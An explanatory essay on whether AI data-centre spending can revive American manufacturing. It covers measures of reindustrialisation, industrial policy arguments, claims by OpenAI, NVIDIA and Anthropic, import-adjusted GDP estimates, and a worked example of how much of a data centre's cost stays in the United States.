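# AI infrastructure as a route to American reindustrialisation

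## What reindustrialisation means and what an AI build-out buys

Reindustrialisation is a sustained rise in a country's manufacturing, usually after a long decline. In the United States, AI companies, government officials and some economists argue that building AI infrastructure can bring this about. AI infrastructure consists of the chips, servers, data-centre buildings, cooling machinery, electrical equipment and power stations that artificial intelligence runs on. Four companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, chiefly to build this infrastructure, and much of what they buy has to be manufactured. The factories that make it may be outside the United States, and they may employ few people. Writers on the subject often use the word reindustrialisation without saying whether they mean more American production or more factory jobs.

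### Four measures of manufacturing

The most familiar measure of reindustrialisation is factory employment, the number of people manufacturers employ. Economists tend to prefer manufacturing value added, which is what factories sell minus what they pay other producers for materials, parts and services. GDP is the sum of value added across every producer in an economy. A third measure is productive capacity, which is how much factories could make at full practical output, whether or not they have the orders. A fourth is the range of strategic goods a country makes for itself, such as advanced chips or large transformers, which it would struggle to do without in a war or an embargo. One plant that makes such goods may matter more on this measure than a hundred other plants.

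Sales figures for AI hardware can be very misleading, so value added matters. An imaginary plant in Texas might buy $900 million of chips and circuit boards from Asia, assemble them into servers and sell the servers for $1 billion. Its value added would be at most $100 million, and the rest of the price would pay for work done abroad.

Whether a country is reindustrialising can depend on the measure used, because it can gain on one while losing on another. Suppose ten furniture factories close that together employed 5,000 people and added $400 million of value a year, and one chip plant opens with 2,000 workers and $1 billion of annual value added. Manufacturing value added rises by $600 million a year, and the country now makes a strategic good it used to import, but factory employment falls by 3,000.

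American factory employment has declined unevenly since its all-time peak of 19.6 million jobs in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Manufacturing's share of non-farm employment had peaked earlier, reaching a peacetime high of 32% in 1953. Each of the five recessions between 1979 and 2019 cut factory employment, and it never fully recovered from any of them. It fell from about 17.3 million in 2000 to fewer than 11.5 million by early 2010. The think tank EIG (2024) attributes the long decline to automation and other technological change, international trade, and a broad shift towards service work in many advanced economies. Employment slowly recovered to 12.8 million by June 2019 and was almost the same in April 2025, at 12.77 million, according to the Bureau's *Manufacturing* page. The official count has lately risen, although Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment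 Recovery?*, finds very little recovery among blue-collar workers. Returning to the 2000 level would take roughly 4.5 million more jobs.

### The case for industrial policy, and the case against

Most plans for reviving manufacturing involve industrial policy. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of recent research, defines this as government policies that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal. The government chooses to promote one activity and, usually without saying so, not another. Subsidies are the obvious instrument, as in the CHIPS Act, a recent American law that supports domestic chip making. Tariffs, exemptions from regulations, cheap land and tailored training also qualify. Governments normally attach conditions to the help. They may restrict it to firms of a certain size or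 region, or pay only once a firm has made a promised investment or hired an agreed number of people.

Economists offer three main reasons for such intervention. One is that a firm's activity may benefit others who pay nothing for it, so the firm does less of it than would be good for the country. Much of this benefit comes from learning. A producer's costs fall as it gains experience, and its rivals and suppliers pick up some of what it has learned. The first firm to try a new product also shows other firms whether it can sell at a profit. Juhász and colleagues extend this reasoning to national security and good jobs. Buying a domestic chip instead of a foreign one makes the country a little less dependent on imports, but the buyer has no reason to count that benefit when comparing prices. Good jobs may reduce crime and addiction in the places that have them.

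Another reason is that some investments are profitable only if several firms make them together. A manufacturer of large transformers might expand only if a domestic mill rolled more of the special steel they need, while the mill might add a production line only if the manufacturer expanded. Each waits for the other, and neither invests, although both would have made money. A government may be able to fix this cheaply by asking the firms to commit at the same time, or by guaranteeing their investments against loss. If the firms were held back only by waiting for each other, the investments will be profitable and the guarantee will cost nothing.

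Governments also supply inputs that suit some industries and not others. They can build a port near a copper mine or a steel complex, and fund a college to train electricians or chip-plant technicians. Since public money cannot pay for everything, officials favour some industries whether they mean to or not, and doing so deliberately is called industrial policy.

The usual objections are practical. Officials may not know where the spillovers are or how large they are, and so back the wrong industries, or they may know and still give the money to whoever lobbies hardest. Critics summarise both worries by saying that governments cannot pick winners. Juhász and colleagues reply that a government backing many uncertain ventures should expect some to fail, as an investor with a sensible portfolio does, and should be judged on whether it can stop supporting the ones that do. The US Department of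 Energy guaranteed loans to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that then collapsed, and gave similar support to Tesla, which survived a difficult period and became one of the world's leading carmakers. The reply has some force, but cutting off a failing plant is hard when a congressional district depends on it, so the lobbying objection applies to ending a programme at least as much as to starting one.

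The evidence now favours intervention more than it used to. Older studies mostly looked for correlations between government support and growth, and Juhász and colleagues show that such correlations cannot separate a government that develops industries from one that rewards its friends. Newer studies look more closely at cause and effect in particular episodes, including the protection of young shipbuilding and heavy industries, the public research behind the space race, and the American manufacturing drive of the Second World War. They tend to find that policy moved resources in the intended direction, often with large and lasting effects on what a place produced. This does not show that the policy was worth its cost, since a subsidy may raise investment in steel when the market failure is in pharmaceuticals. The three economists also think industrial policy can work without restoring the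 factory workforce of 1979. They expect manufacturing's share of employment to keep shrinking, and they advise governments to develop industrial policies for services.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

An AI data centre is a building full of computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. Processor chips carry out the calculations, and memory chips feed them data. Manufacturers mount the chips on boards and assemble the boards into servers, which stand in racks beside storage devices and the networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work on one task. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the building needs chillers, pumps and fans. Transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use, switchgear directs the current and cuts it off during a fault, and batteries and generators cover interruptions. The electricity comes from power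 plants, some on the public grid and some on the site.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Guide to Industry Classifications for International Surveys 2022* (2022) divides these layers among four sectors instead of treating them as one industry. It follows the North American Industry Classification System, which American statistical agencies use to sort businesses.

| Layer | Official industry and code | Sector |
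|---|---|---|
| Chips | Semiconductors and other electronic components (3344) | Manufacturing |
| Servers and storage | Computer and peripheral equipment (3341) | Manufacturing |
| Networking | Communications equipment (3342) | Manufacturing |
| Cooling | Ventilation, heating, air-conditioning and commercial refrigeration equipment (3334) | Manufacturing |
| Transformers and switchgear | Electrical equipment (3353) | Manufacturing |
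| Turbines for power plants | Engines, turbines and power transmission equipment (3336) | Manufacturing |
| The building | Construction of buildings (2360); specialty trade contractors (2380) | Construction |
| Electricity supply | Electric power generation, transmission and distribution (2211) | Utilities |
| Running the data centre | Computing infrastructure providers and related services (5182) | Information |

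Most data-centre spending goes on computers. McKinsey's *The data center dividend* projects about $6.7 trillion of data-centre spending worldwide over several years, or roughly 1% of global GDP annually. Servers account for about $3.5 trillion and storage for another $0.8 trillion, together nearly two-thirds of the total. Concrete, cooling plant, power supply and everything else make up the rest. Where the servers and their chips are made therefore affects the industrial result more than where the steel frame is made.

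The main buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that build very large data centres for their own computing and for the cloud services they sell. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the 2026 spending plans of the four largest as of late October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion planned in January. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The total for the year will be nearly three times the level of two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

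These figures are for capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. They don't measure orders to American factories, because they cover each company's projects worldwide and include the full price of imported servers. Some of the assets, such as Amazon's warehouses, also have little to do with AI.

### Is a data centre a factory?

In *Stop calling it the cloud. It's a factory*, Paul Sracic (2026), a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that data centres are factories. He was responding to a growing backlash against them, which he blames partly on a misunderstanding of what they do. In his account, the raw material is data, which companies gather from the internet in enormous quantities. Clusters of specialised chips process it into a trained model that can generate text, images or analysis on demand, and other businesses use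 that model as an input, as they would steel. The processing is largely automatic, but the plant needs pipefitters, electricians and heating and cooling specialists for as long as it runs. Sracic accepts that data centres burden their surroundings, as steel mills did with soot and polluted rivers, but he argues that if Americans refuse to host them, another country will, probably with less care for the environment.

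Official statistics define manufacturing differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Sector 31-33--Manufacturing* defines the sector by the "mechanical, physical, or chemical transformation of materials, substances, or components into new products". Publishing belongs to the information sector instead, because customers value a book or a software disc for the information it carries rather than for the object itself. The 2022 edition of the classification, which World Of Taxonomy reproduces, keeps that exclusion. Computing infrastructure providers also belong to the information sector, and World Of Taxonomy lists cloud storage and the rental of computing capacity among the examples under their code.

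The Census Bureau concedes that the boundary of manufacturing is somewhat blurry. It counts milk bottling and tyre retreading as manufacturing but excludes logging, and it classes assembling computers to a customer's order as wholesale or retail trade. Sracic could fairly reply that a convention with so many odd cases might allow one more, but by his own description a trained model is valuable for the information it contains, which is the Bureau's reason for excluding publishing. His point that the cloud is a physical place with heavy machinery and manual trades is stronger, though the same is true of a hospital or an airport.

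If analysts counted data centres as factories, every new one would by definition raise manufacturing employment and value added, even if all its machines were imported. Under the official classification, a data centre contributes to American manufacturing only through what it buys from American factories.

Job estimates usually add together three groups. Direct jobs are at the project itself, first for builders and then for the technicians and guards who work there afterwards. Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, such as a plant that makes its switchgear. Induced jobs are in the restaurants, shops and doctors' offices where all these workers spend their pay. Only the indirect group contains many factory workers, and it also includes people at trucking firms and engineering consultancies. A developer's claim that a data centre "supports" 5,000 jobs therefore doesn't show how many are in manufacturing.

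A widely reported investment count shows how the mixture can produce an apparent industrial boom. The consultancies Trendeo and McKinsey and the French engineering school CESI publish an annual monitor of industrial projects around the world. Its investment total for 2025 was $1.8 trillion, 32% more than the year before, according to The Manila Times' *Industrial investment surges on AI, data centres* (2026). The American figure almost doubled, from $404 billion to $793 billion. Chip plants led American investment in 2021 and 2023, but data centres and AI infrastructure, where investment had grown fivefold in two years, accounted for much of the latest rise.

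If a country's factory projects stayed at $300 billion while its data-centre projects grew from $100 billion to $500 billion, its total "industrial investment" would double with no change in factory building. In the United States, spending on data-centre construction is almost four times its 2021 level, while spending on other structures has stayed essentially flat, according to S&P Global's *Data center investment moves macro needle*. Those other structures include offices and shops as well as factories, so the figures do not isolate factory building, but they do suggest that data centres can raise an investment total on their own.

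The monitor's figures for China are another reason for caution. They fall by 92%, from $555 billion in 2022 to $46 billion in 2025. Trendeo's chief executive, David Cousquer, attributes the fall to tariff-related factors. Tariffs may well have driven away some projects, but so large a fall is hard to reconcile with China still having the world's largest manufacturing sector. The monitor probably captures only some kinds of project.

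## The argument for an AI-led industrial revival

Much of the case for an AI-led industrial revival comes from companies that want to build data centres or sell equipment to them. OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, was an early advocate. Its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US* calls AI "an unmissable opportunity to revitalize the American Dream and reindustrialize the US". Other advocates include the chip designer NVIDIA, the AI company Anthropic, the White House, and a few economists and investors. They mean different things by a revival, so evidence that would support one advocate's claim may be irrelevant to another's.

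### OpenAI's case

OpenAI developed the idea in three documents in 2025, all written to influence federal policy. In May, Park (2025), the company's head of policy for the United States and Canada, told the Department of Energy that AI could "catalyze a reindustrialization" and create tens of thousands of jobs in the skilled trades and elsewhere. The department was considering how to use its land for AI infrastructure. Park asked for low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and tax incentives, particularly for newer companies.

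OpenAI made the argument most fully in *Electrons Are Destiny*, published in September 2025. The paper starts from a shortage of electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. OpenAI argues that if the United States builds more power plants and transmission lines, companies will be able to make chips there, and later robots and AI-powered consumer devices. Orders for steel, cement and other materials would revive regions that have been losing industry for decades. OpenAI expects hundreds of thousands of permanent, well-paid jobs, up from the tens of thousands Park had promised four months earlier. The larger number seems to cover a much larger project, including a rebuilt national grid, but OpenAI doesn't show how it reached either number.

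OpenAI's chip proposal is meant to bring factories to the United States by securing demand for their output. The CHIPS Act helps pay for chip plants, but a manufacturer may still hold back if it doubts that customers will buy the chips. OpenAI wants the government to guarantee AI companies' loans for buying American-made chips. Lenders would then charge less, and AI companies, which OpenAI calls "natural demand anchors", could commit to large orders in advance. Chip makers could then expand knowing they had buyers. The scheme addresses a real coordination problem, although taxpayers would bear the loss if an AI company could not repay.

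OpenAI also wanted the government to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise some orders and finance domestic production for national defence. AI projects would then get scarce turbines and transformers sooner. President Trump issued two determinations under the Act in April 2026, covering grid infrastructure and large-scale energy infrastructure, according to Sofi's *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (2026).

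In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a longer list of requests (Lehane, 2025). He wanted Congress to extend an existing tax credit for chip plants to transformers, the special steel they contain, AI servers and data centres. He also proposed a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials. OpenAI promised to work with American suppliers, and it put out a request to manufacturers in January 2026. The company had committed to $500 billion of data centres under Stargate, its building programme, and a tax credit would make those cheaper even if no American factory opened to supply them.

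### OpenAI's projections

Lehane says the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could bring more than 5% of additional GDP growth over three years. He attributes the figure to an "internal analysis" and discloses nothing else about the method. Readers can't tell whether the analysis subtracts the value of imported chips, or whether it counts the benefits of using AI as well as those of building the infrastructure.

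The return this investment would need depends heavily on what the 5% measures. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so $1 trillion spread evenly over three years is about 1.1% of GDP annually, even if every dollar stays in the country. If the 5% means the extra output of all three years combined, or roughly $1.5 trillion, each dollar invested would have to generate $1.50 of GDP, which is optimistic but conceivable. If it means that GDP would be 5% higher by the third year, the economy would have to produce an extra $1.5 trillion in that year alone, on spending of about $330 billion. Only large productivity gains from AI itself could plausibly do that, and those might come from offices as easily as from factories.

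Lehane also cites an analysis that OpenAI commissioned of its own building plans. It estimates that, over five years, the plans would require about 20% of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. OpenAI's public summary, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), applies the figure to data centres and energy infrastructure together. The figure is for workers needed, which may be very different from the number of jobs the projects add. An electrician who leaves a hospital site for a data centre counts towards the 20%, but total employment hasn't changed. Most of these trades are in construction, so the figure is weak evidence about factory work.

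Lehane wants the government to adopt the third number, 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, as a target. By his count, the United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024. Twice that would still be less than a quarter of what China added that year.

OpenAI has disclosed more about an earlier study, for which it hired outside experts to estimate what a five-gigawatt data centre would do for various states (OpenAI, 2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc OpenAI showed the White House* gives some of the assumptions: each site would cost $100 billion and employ 4,000 people (80 per 100 megawatts), plus an average of 14,000 during construction. OpenAI told a federal agency that one such site could create or support about 40,000 jobs and add $17–20 billion to a state's GDP. If both sets of figures come from the same model, more than half of the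 40,000 jobs would be away from the site, in places such as restaurants and shops. The state estimates exclude jobs in chip making and new energy infrastructure, so they may understate the total and are little help in judging whether data centres revive manufacturing.

### Four versions of the argument

Lordstown, Ohio, illustrates the most common version of the argument, in which demand for equipment revives factories. General Motors used to build cars there. In August 2025 Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that had taken over the plant, announced the sale of the plant to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The two companies plan to make data-centre equipment on the site, according to *Data Centers, Riches and Rebellion in Big Tech's Inland Empire* (Jackson, 2026).

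Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, often argues that AI is reindustrialising America. In *NVIDIA and Partners Build in America, for America* (2026), NVIDIA reports his speech at the opening of a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese company Wistron makes modules containing NVIDIA's chips. Wistron had committed a total of $700 million, which had created just over 500 jobs, with 1,000 due by the end of the year. Huang said that new chip plants, computer plants and "AI factories" had let the country "really reindustrialize for the first time in a long time". AI factories are his name for data centres, which official statistics don't count as manufacturing. At another site he said that most of the hundreds of thousands of jobs being created were in manufacturing plants, but he included construction workers among them.

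NVIDIA plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States with its partners. It also publishes estimates by the consultancy Public First that demand driven by NVIDIA will add $485 billion to American GDP in 2026 and that infrastructure using its chips supports more than 100,000 jobs, but it gives no method for either. Dividing the first figure by the second gives nearly $5 million of GDP per job, about 25 times the national average. The estimates may cover different activities, but much of the GDP is probably chip design and profit rather than factory work. NVIDIA earns money from every data centre that uses its chips, wherever its suppliers make them.

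Advocates of secure supply argue that America needs its own factories because imports might stop. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projects that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. Domestic producers of transformers and circuit breakers could take about three years to deliver, while imports might suddenly be cut off or contain hidden access points for hackers. Anthropic proposes that the government promise to buy such equipment whenever its price falls below a set level. Manufacturers could then expand with less fear of a glut, and the country would acquire spare equipment for emergencies. The company also predicts tens of thousands of jobs, but it wants domestic manufacturing mainly so that data centres can open on time. Anthropic needs these data centres itself, and expected to use five gigawatts to train a single model in 2028.

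Josh Zoffer, a former official at President Biden's National Economic Council who now invests in the AI sector, argued in the Financial Times in 2026 for using data-centre demand to rebuild supply chains. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) quotes his description of data centres as a "crucial test of US industrial resolve" and draws a parallel with rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. California's Mountain Pass mine was once central to American supply. By 2000 its owners had drastically cut production because of environmental concerns, regulation and cheaper Chinese competition, and American industry depended on imports for more than 90% of its needs. Individual buyers saved money, but the prices they paid did not reflect the country's vulnerability. The parallel fits a factory making electrical transformers better than a data centre, since a country can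 fill a data centre with imported machines and remain just as dependent on foreign factories.

The Trump administration wants chip plants for similar reasons. *America's AI Action Plan*, which it published in July 2025, proposed to "restore American semiconductor manufacturing" by speeding up permits and continuing the CHIPS programme. The plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), promises protection from foreign disruption and "thousands of high-paying jobs", a much smaller number than OpenAI's. The administration wants to beat China in AI, but it also needs to persuade voters.

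The argument's appeal to voters relies more on the claim that building revives poor regions. According to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), Trump wrote in August 2026 that the only reason to refuse data centres was a wish to end up "backwards and poor". Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to a pro-AI political fund, was preparing to spend $50 million defending data centres, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It hoped to win over local opponents with the promise of jobs, lower taxes and a new industrial revival.

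In *An AI Innovation Toolbox for Governors*, Michael Mandel (2025), chief economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a more detailed regional case. He points out that American businesses invested $700 billion in software in 2024, about as much as consumers spent on motor vehicles, and states have long competed to attract carmakers. The institute concedes that an average data centre might employ only about 200 people, but Mandel (2026), in *Mandel in The Atlantic*, expects the gains to grow as companies that need very fast responses, such as those running autonomous vehicles, settle near data centres. The data centres are at least as likely to move to the customers. Anthropic says that centres serving users work best close to them, while the huge sites that train models go where developers can get enough power. A remote training site may therefore attract few other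 businesses.

Mandel also believes that AI can make American factories more competitive. *Mandel in the Wyoming Star* (2025) compares building data centres to laying railway track. He argues that farming, construction and manufacturing have stagnated compared with digital industries, and that AI could raise their productivity. He made the same point about physical industries in PYMNTS's *AI Policy Shifts From Innovation to Economic Payoff*. The administration's promise of a "new industrial renaissance" also concerns the use of AI in physical industries, since it appears in a passage on drones, self-driving cars and robots. But foreign factories can use AI too, and the administration wants to export complete American AI systems to allies, so American manufacturers would gain an advantage only by adopting AI sooner or using it better. Mandel has a less obvious stake than the companies do, though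 his institute advises states to attract technology investment.

### The premises

The demand version depends on six premises:

1. **The spending reaches domestic producers.** A substantial part of it pays for value added in American factories.
2. **Plants can take root at home.** Companies can make the equipment in the United States well and cheaply enough to keep their customers.
3. **Jobs follow.** Higher production leads manufacturers to employ more people.
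4. **The activity adds to other industry and does not replace it.** Other manufacturers don't shrink because AI projects have taken their workers, finance or parts.
5. **The capacity lasts.** Factories find enough orders after the building boom slows.
6. **Policy can secure what markets would not.** Where private companies would buy abroad or decline to invest, the government can change the result at a reasonable cost.

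The other versions depend on fewer of these, or on weaker forms of them.

| Premise | Demand revives factories | Secure supply | Revival of poor regions | More competitive factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending reaches domestic producers | Yes | For strategic goods | Only if the region makes equipment | No |
| Plants take root | Yes | Yes | Only if the region makes equipment | No |
| Jobs follow | If the goal is employment | No | Yes, for local people | If the goal is employment |
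| Activity adds to other industry | Yes | For other strategic goods | Within the region | Yes |
| Capacity lasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI services must remain available |
| Policy can fill the gaps | Where markets fall short | Yes | Where markets fall short | Where adoption is too slow |

A country could therefore secure its supply of transformers by subsidising a few highly automated plants that create hardly any new jobs. A factory in Wyoming could become more productive using AI that runs entirely on imported chips. Neither result would prove Huang's claim about manufacturing jobs right.

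Lehane, an advocate, agrees with sceptics that foreign suppliers dominate electrical steel, rare earths, semiconductors and other inputs. Advocates and sceptics disagree about whether several years of large orders, with government help, can move enough of that production to the United States. Sceptics doubt that American plants can match foreign costs, and expect much of the money to go abroad in the meantime.

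They also doubt that the jobs will appear. The Spokesman-Review reported concerns in October 2025 that AI investment would not employ people as traditional manufacturing had. In the demand version of the argument, the jobs would be at suppliers, so low employment inside data centres doesn't refute it, but automation could keep employment low at suppliers too. The newspaper also reported that investment in computer equipment had risen more than 45% in a year while spending on traditional industrial equipment had barely moved. One would expect this pattern if AI were crowding out other industry, but also if manufacturers had stopped expanding for unrelated reasons.

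Some of the most important doubts about durability come from manufacturers. Anthropic reports that producers of transformers and circuit breakers are wary of expanding because AI's demand for power might weaken. The demand version of the argument depends on these companies investing. Meta is now building a data centre just north of Bowling Green, Ohio, a city that has seen an industrial boom end before. Jackson writes that oil and natural gas briefly made it a centre of glass making in the late nineteenth century, until the gas ran out.

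Critics who doubt that governments can choose industries well reject the subsidies altogether, while others would attach conditions. Quaglione suggests that companies receiving public loans or tax breaks should pay for their local environmental costs and share some of their profits with the public. In *The Data Center Pause We Need*, Bernstein and Bloom (2026), who both served on President Obama's task force for the car industry, want to pause data centre construction while developers, unions and communities negotiate lasting agreements. A pause would delay the orders that new factories depend on, but local opposition has already led developers to cancel at least $85 billion of projects in three years, and more than two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in their communities.

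## How much of the spending reaches American factories

On plausible assumptions, about a quarter of the cost of a data centre pays for work done in the United States, and much of that goes to builders. Computers make up most of the cost, and American companies import roughly nine-tenths of their high-tech equipment. American makers of cooling systems, machinery and metal goods do report strong demand, although data centres are only one reason for it.

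### Why an imported server does not raise GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it by adding up what people buy:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is consumer spending, I is private investment (including new homes and changes in inventories), G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Investment includes every server that a company installs in the United States, including imported ones, and subtracting imports removes those again. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, describes imports as a "counter-entry that offsets the non-U.S. production" in the other terms.

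If a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $1 billion, and GDP stays the same. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) applies the same reasoning to goods made partly from imported parts. If an American factory puts $10,000 of imported parts into a car and sells it for $30,000, GDP rises by $20,000. Likewise, when an American plant assembles servers from imported chips, GDP rises by the price of the servers minus the cost of the chips.

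Imports do not in themselves lower GDP, though news reports often call them a drag on growth. Without the Taiwanese servers, imports would be $1 billion lower, but so would investment, leaving GDP unchanged. Imports reduce American production only when the buyer would otherwise have bought something American. Menzie Chinn suggests in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, that AI hardware has few domestic substitutes. If so, imported servers neither take many orders from American factories today nor bring them any.

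### How much AI investment has added to growth

Estimates of AI investment's contribution to American growth in 2025 ranged from nearly all of it to almost none. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. Furman did not deduct imports, but the Richmond Fed repeated his figure as AI's share of growth and concluded that AI was contributing more than consumer spending.

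*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a St. Louis Fed study, has more careful figures. AI-related investment contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, before subtracting imports. Investment in information technology contributed 0.81 points in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add together the contributions of software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and computer parts. Trade statistics do not show whether an imported computer goes to a business or a household, so they multiply the import figures by capital goods' share of all imports of capital and consumer goods, and do the same for exports.

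Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 before imports were deducted, and only 0.14 afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026 it contributed 0.73 points after a deduction of 0.45, which implies about 1.18 points before the deduction. So imports cancelled about four-fifths of the contribution in one quarter and less than two-fifths in the next. Timing may explain part of the difference. A server that arrives in December and is installed in February counts as an import in December, but the estimate leaves out inventories, so it doesn't count the server as spending until February.

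Estimates for longer periods are steadier. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, by James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. It attributes 50% of growth to information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction, a category that includes medical instruments and photocopiers. The share falls to 44% when only computers and software are counted, and to 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. The 36% still includes ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI, so Knightley estimates AI's share at about a third.

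The latest figures are less favourable. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from the 3.4% that the agency first reported, and investment and imports both rose. Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software grew by about as much as imports of computers and chips, which would leave a net contribution close to zero. This probably understates AI's contribution, because it deducts all imported semiconductors, including those used in cars and household appliances, and leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which was based on the first release, James Hamilton described the gross contribution of AI investment as big and the net contribution as "more modest".

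Economists therefore disagree partly because they count different things as AI, and partly because they treat imports differently. Expressing AI's contribution as a percentage of growth also makes the results harder to compare, since the percentage rises when the rest of the economy is weak. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts revised growth of 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025. A contribution of 0.14 points would be 70% of that. The larger contribution of 0.73 points in the following quarter was only 35% of the 2.1% growth that the government reported at the time. A weak economy probably inflated Furman's 92% as well, because growth in the first quarter of 2025 was close to zero.

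AI could add substantially to GDP through the work of programmers and builders while adding hardly anything to manufacturing, so even a perfect estimate of its net contribution would not measure how much of the spending reaches factories. Soto and colleagues find that software and computers make the largest positive contributions, but that imports offset much of the contribution from computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank of Italy, reports that software investment is about three times as large as hardware investment. Estimating the factories' share requires looking at what a data centre contains.

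### Where the parts come from

Servers and storage make up about 64% of data-centre spending in McKinsey's projection, and the servers and their chips come largely from Asia. Carpinelli and colleagues describe a supply chain that begins in the United States, where companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom design the processors. Factories in Asia, mostly those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, then make them. Some American chip plants have also begun production with federal subsidies. Micron, an American company, supplies memory, as do Asian manufacturers. Server makers assemble the parts in Asia, the United States and Mexico, and this final stage is the hardest to trace because a rack of servers contains thousands of components.

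Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) estimate in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that about 90% of high-tech equipment comes from abroad. They divide imports of such equipment by American business investment in it, which may overstate dependence because some of the imports go to households or are re-exported. Knightley puts American imports of technology goods at about $60 billion a month, three times their level two years earlier, and exports at $17 billion.

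The other layers of a data centre depend on imports too. In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, used a large language model to judge which of the more than 18,000 product codes in American trade statistics are relevant to AI infrastructure. The model rated 645 of them highly relevant, and Waugh finds that these goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Computing hardware accounts for only about half of these imports, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). The rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment and similar goods.

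Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of these imports, according to *Much more than microchips*, Horwich's (2026) summary of Waugh's work. Mainland China supplies less than a tenth. Mexico is a major source of the electrical, cooling and networking products. Mexican equipment may contain a good deal of American work, because the United States also exports AI-related goods to Mexico and Waugh believes that some supply chains cross the border several times.

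AI projects do not use everything on Waugh's list, which includes goods such as refined copper that also go into houses and cars. But imports of the listed goods grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by only 3%. The two groups had followed nearly identical trends until they began to diverge in early 2024, and AI demand is the most likely explanation. Tariffs probably widened the gap in 2025, when AI-related goods faced an effective rate of 4.5% and other goods 12.1%, but they can't explain why it began in 2024.

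The building is the most American part of a data centre because local crews have to pour the concrete, raise the frame and run the cables on site. Factories benefit from this work only by supplying materials such as steel and cement.

### A worked example

The domestic value added by a data centre is the part of its cost that pays for work done in the United States:

domestic value added = total spending × the sum over components of (cost share × domestic share)

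The table below breaks down the cost of a hypothetical $10 billion data centre. The cost share of servers and storage comes from McKinsey's projection. The domestic shares of servers, storage and networking equipment follow from the estimate by Fiori and colleagues that 90% of high-tech equipment is foreign. The other numbers are assumptions.

| Component | Share of cost | Domestic share | Domestic value added |
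|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and storage, including chips | 64% | 10% | $0.64 billion |
| Networking | 6% | 10% | $0.06 billion |
| Electrical equipment | 12% | 50% | $0.60 billion |
| Cooling | 6% | 50% | $0.30 billion |
| Building and site work | 12% | 90% | $1.08 billion |
| **Total** | **100%** | **27%** | **$2.68 billion** |

About 27 cents of each dollar stays in the country, 16 from equipment and 11 from construction. Nine-tenths of the computers' value is foreign, but they are such a large part of the cost that they still add slightly more to the domestic total than American electrical equipment does. If computers took 75% of the budget instead of 64%, and everything else shrank in proportion, the domestic total would fall to about 22 cents.

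The result depends mainly on where companies make the chips and servers:

| Servers and storage | Their domestic share | Domestic value added of the whole data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely foreign | 0% | $2.04 billion |
| As in the first table | 10% | $2.68 billion |
| Final assembly also moves to the United States | 20% | $3.32 billion |
| Most chip and memory production moves too | 60% | $5.88 billion |

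Each ten-percentage-point increase in the domestic share of the computers is worth $640 million. Raising the domestic share of electrical equipment from half to 100 percent would be worth slightly less, $600 million. Moving final assembly of the computers to the United States therefore helps about as much as replacing all imported transformers, switchgear and batteries, but a large gain requires making the chips domestically.

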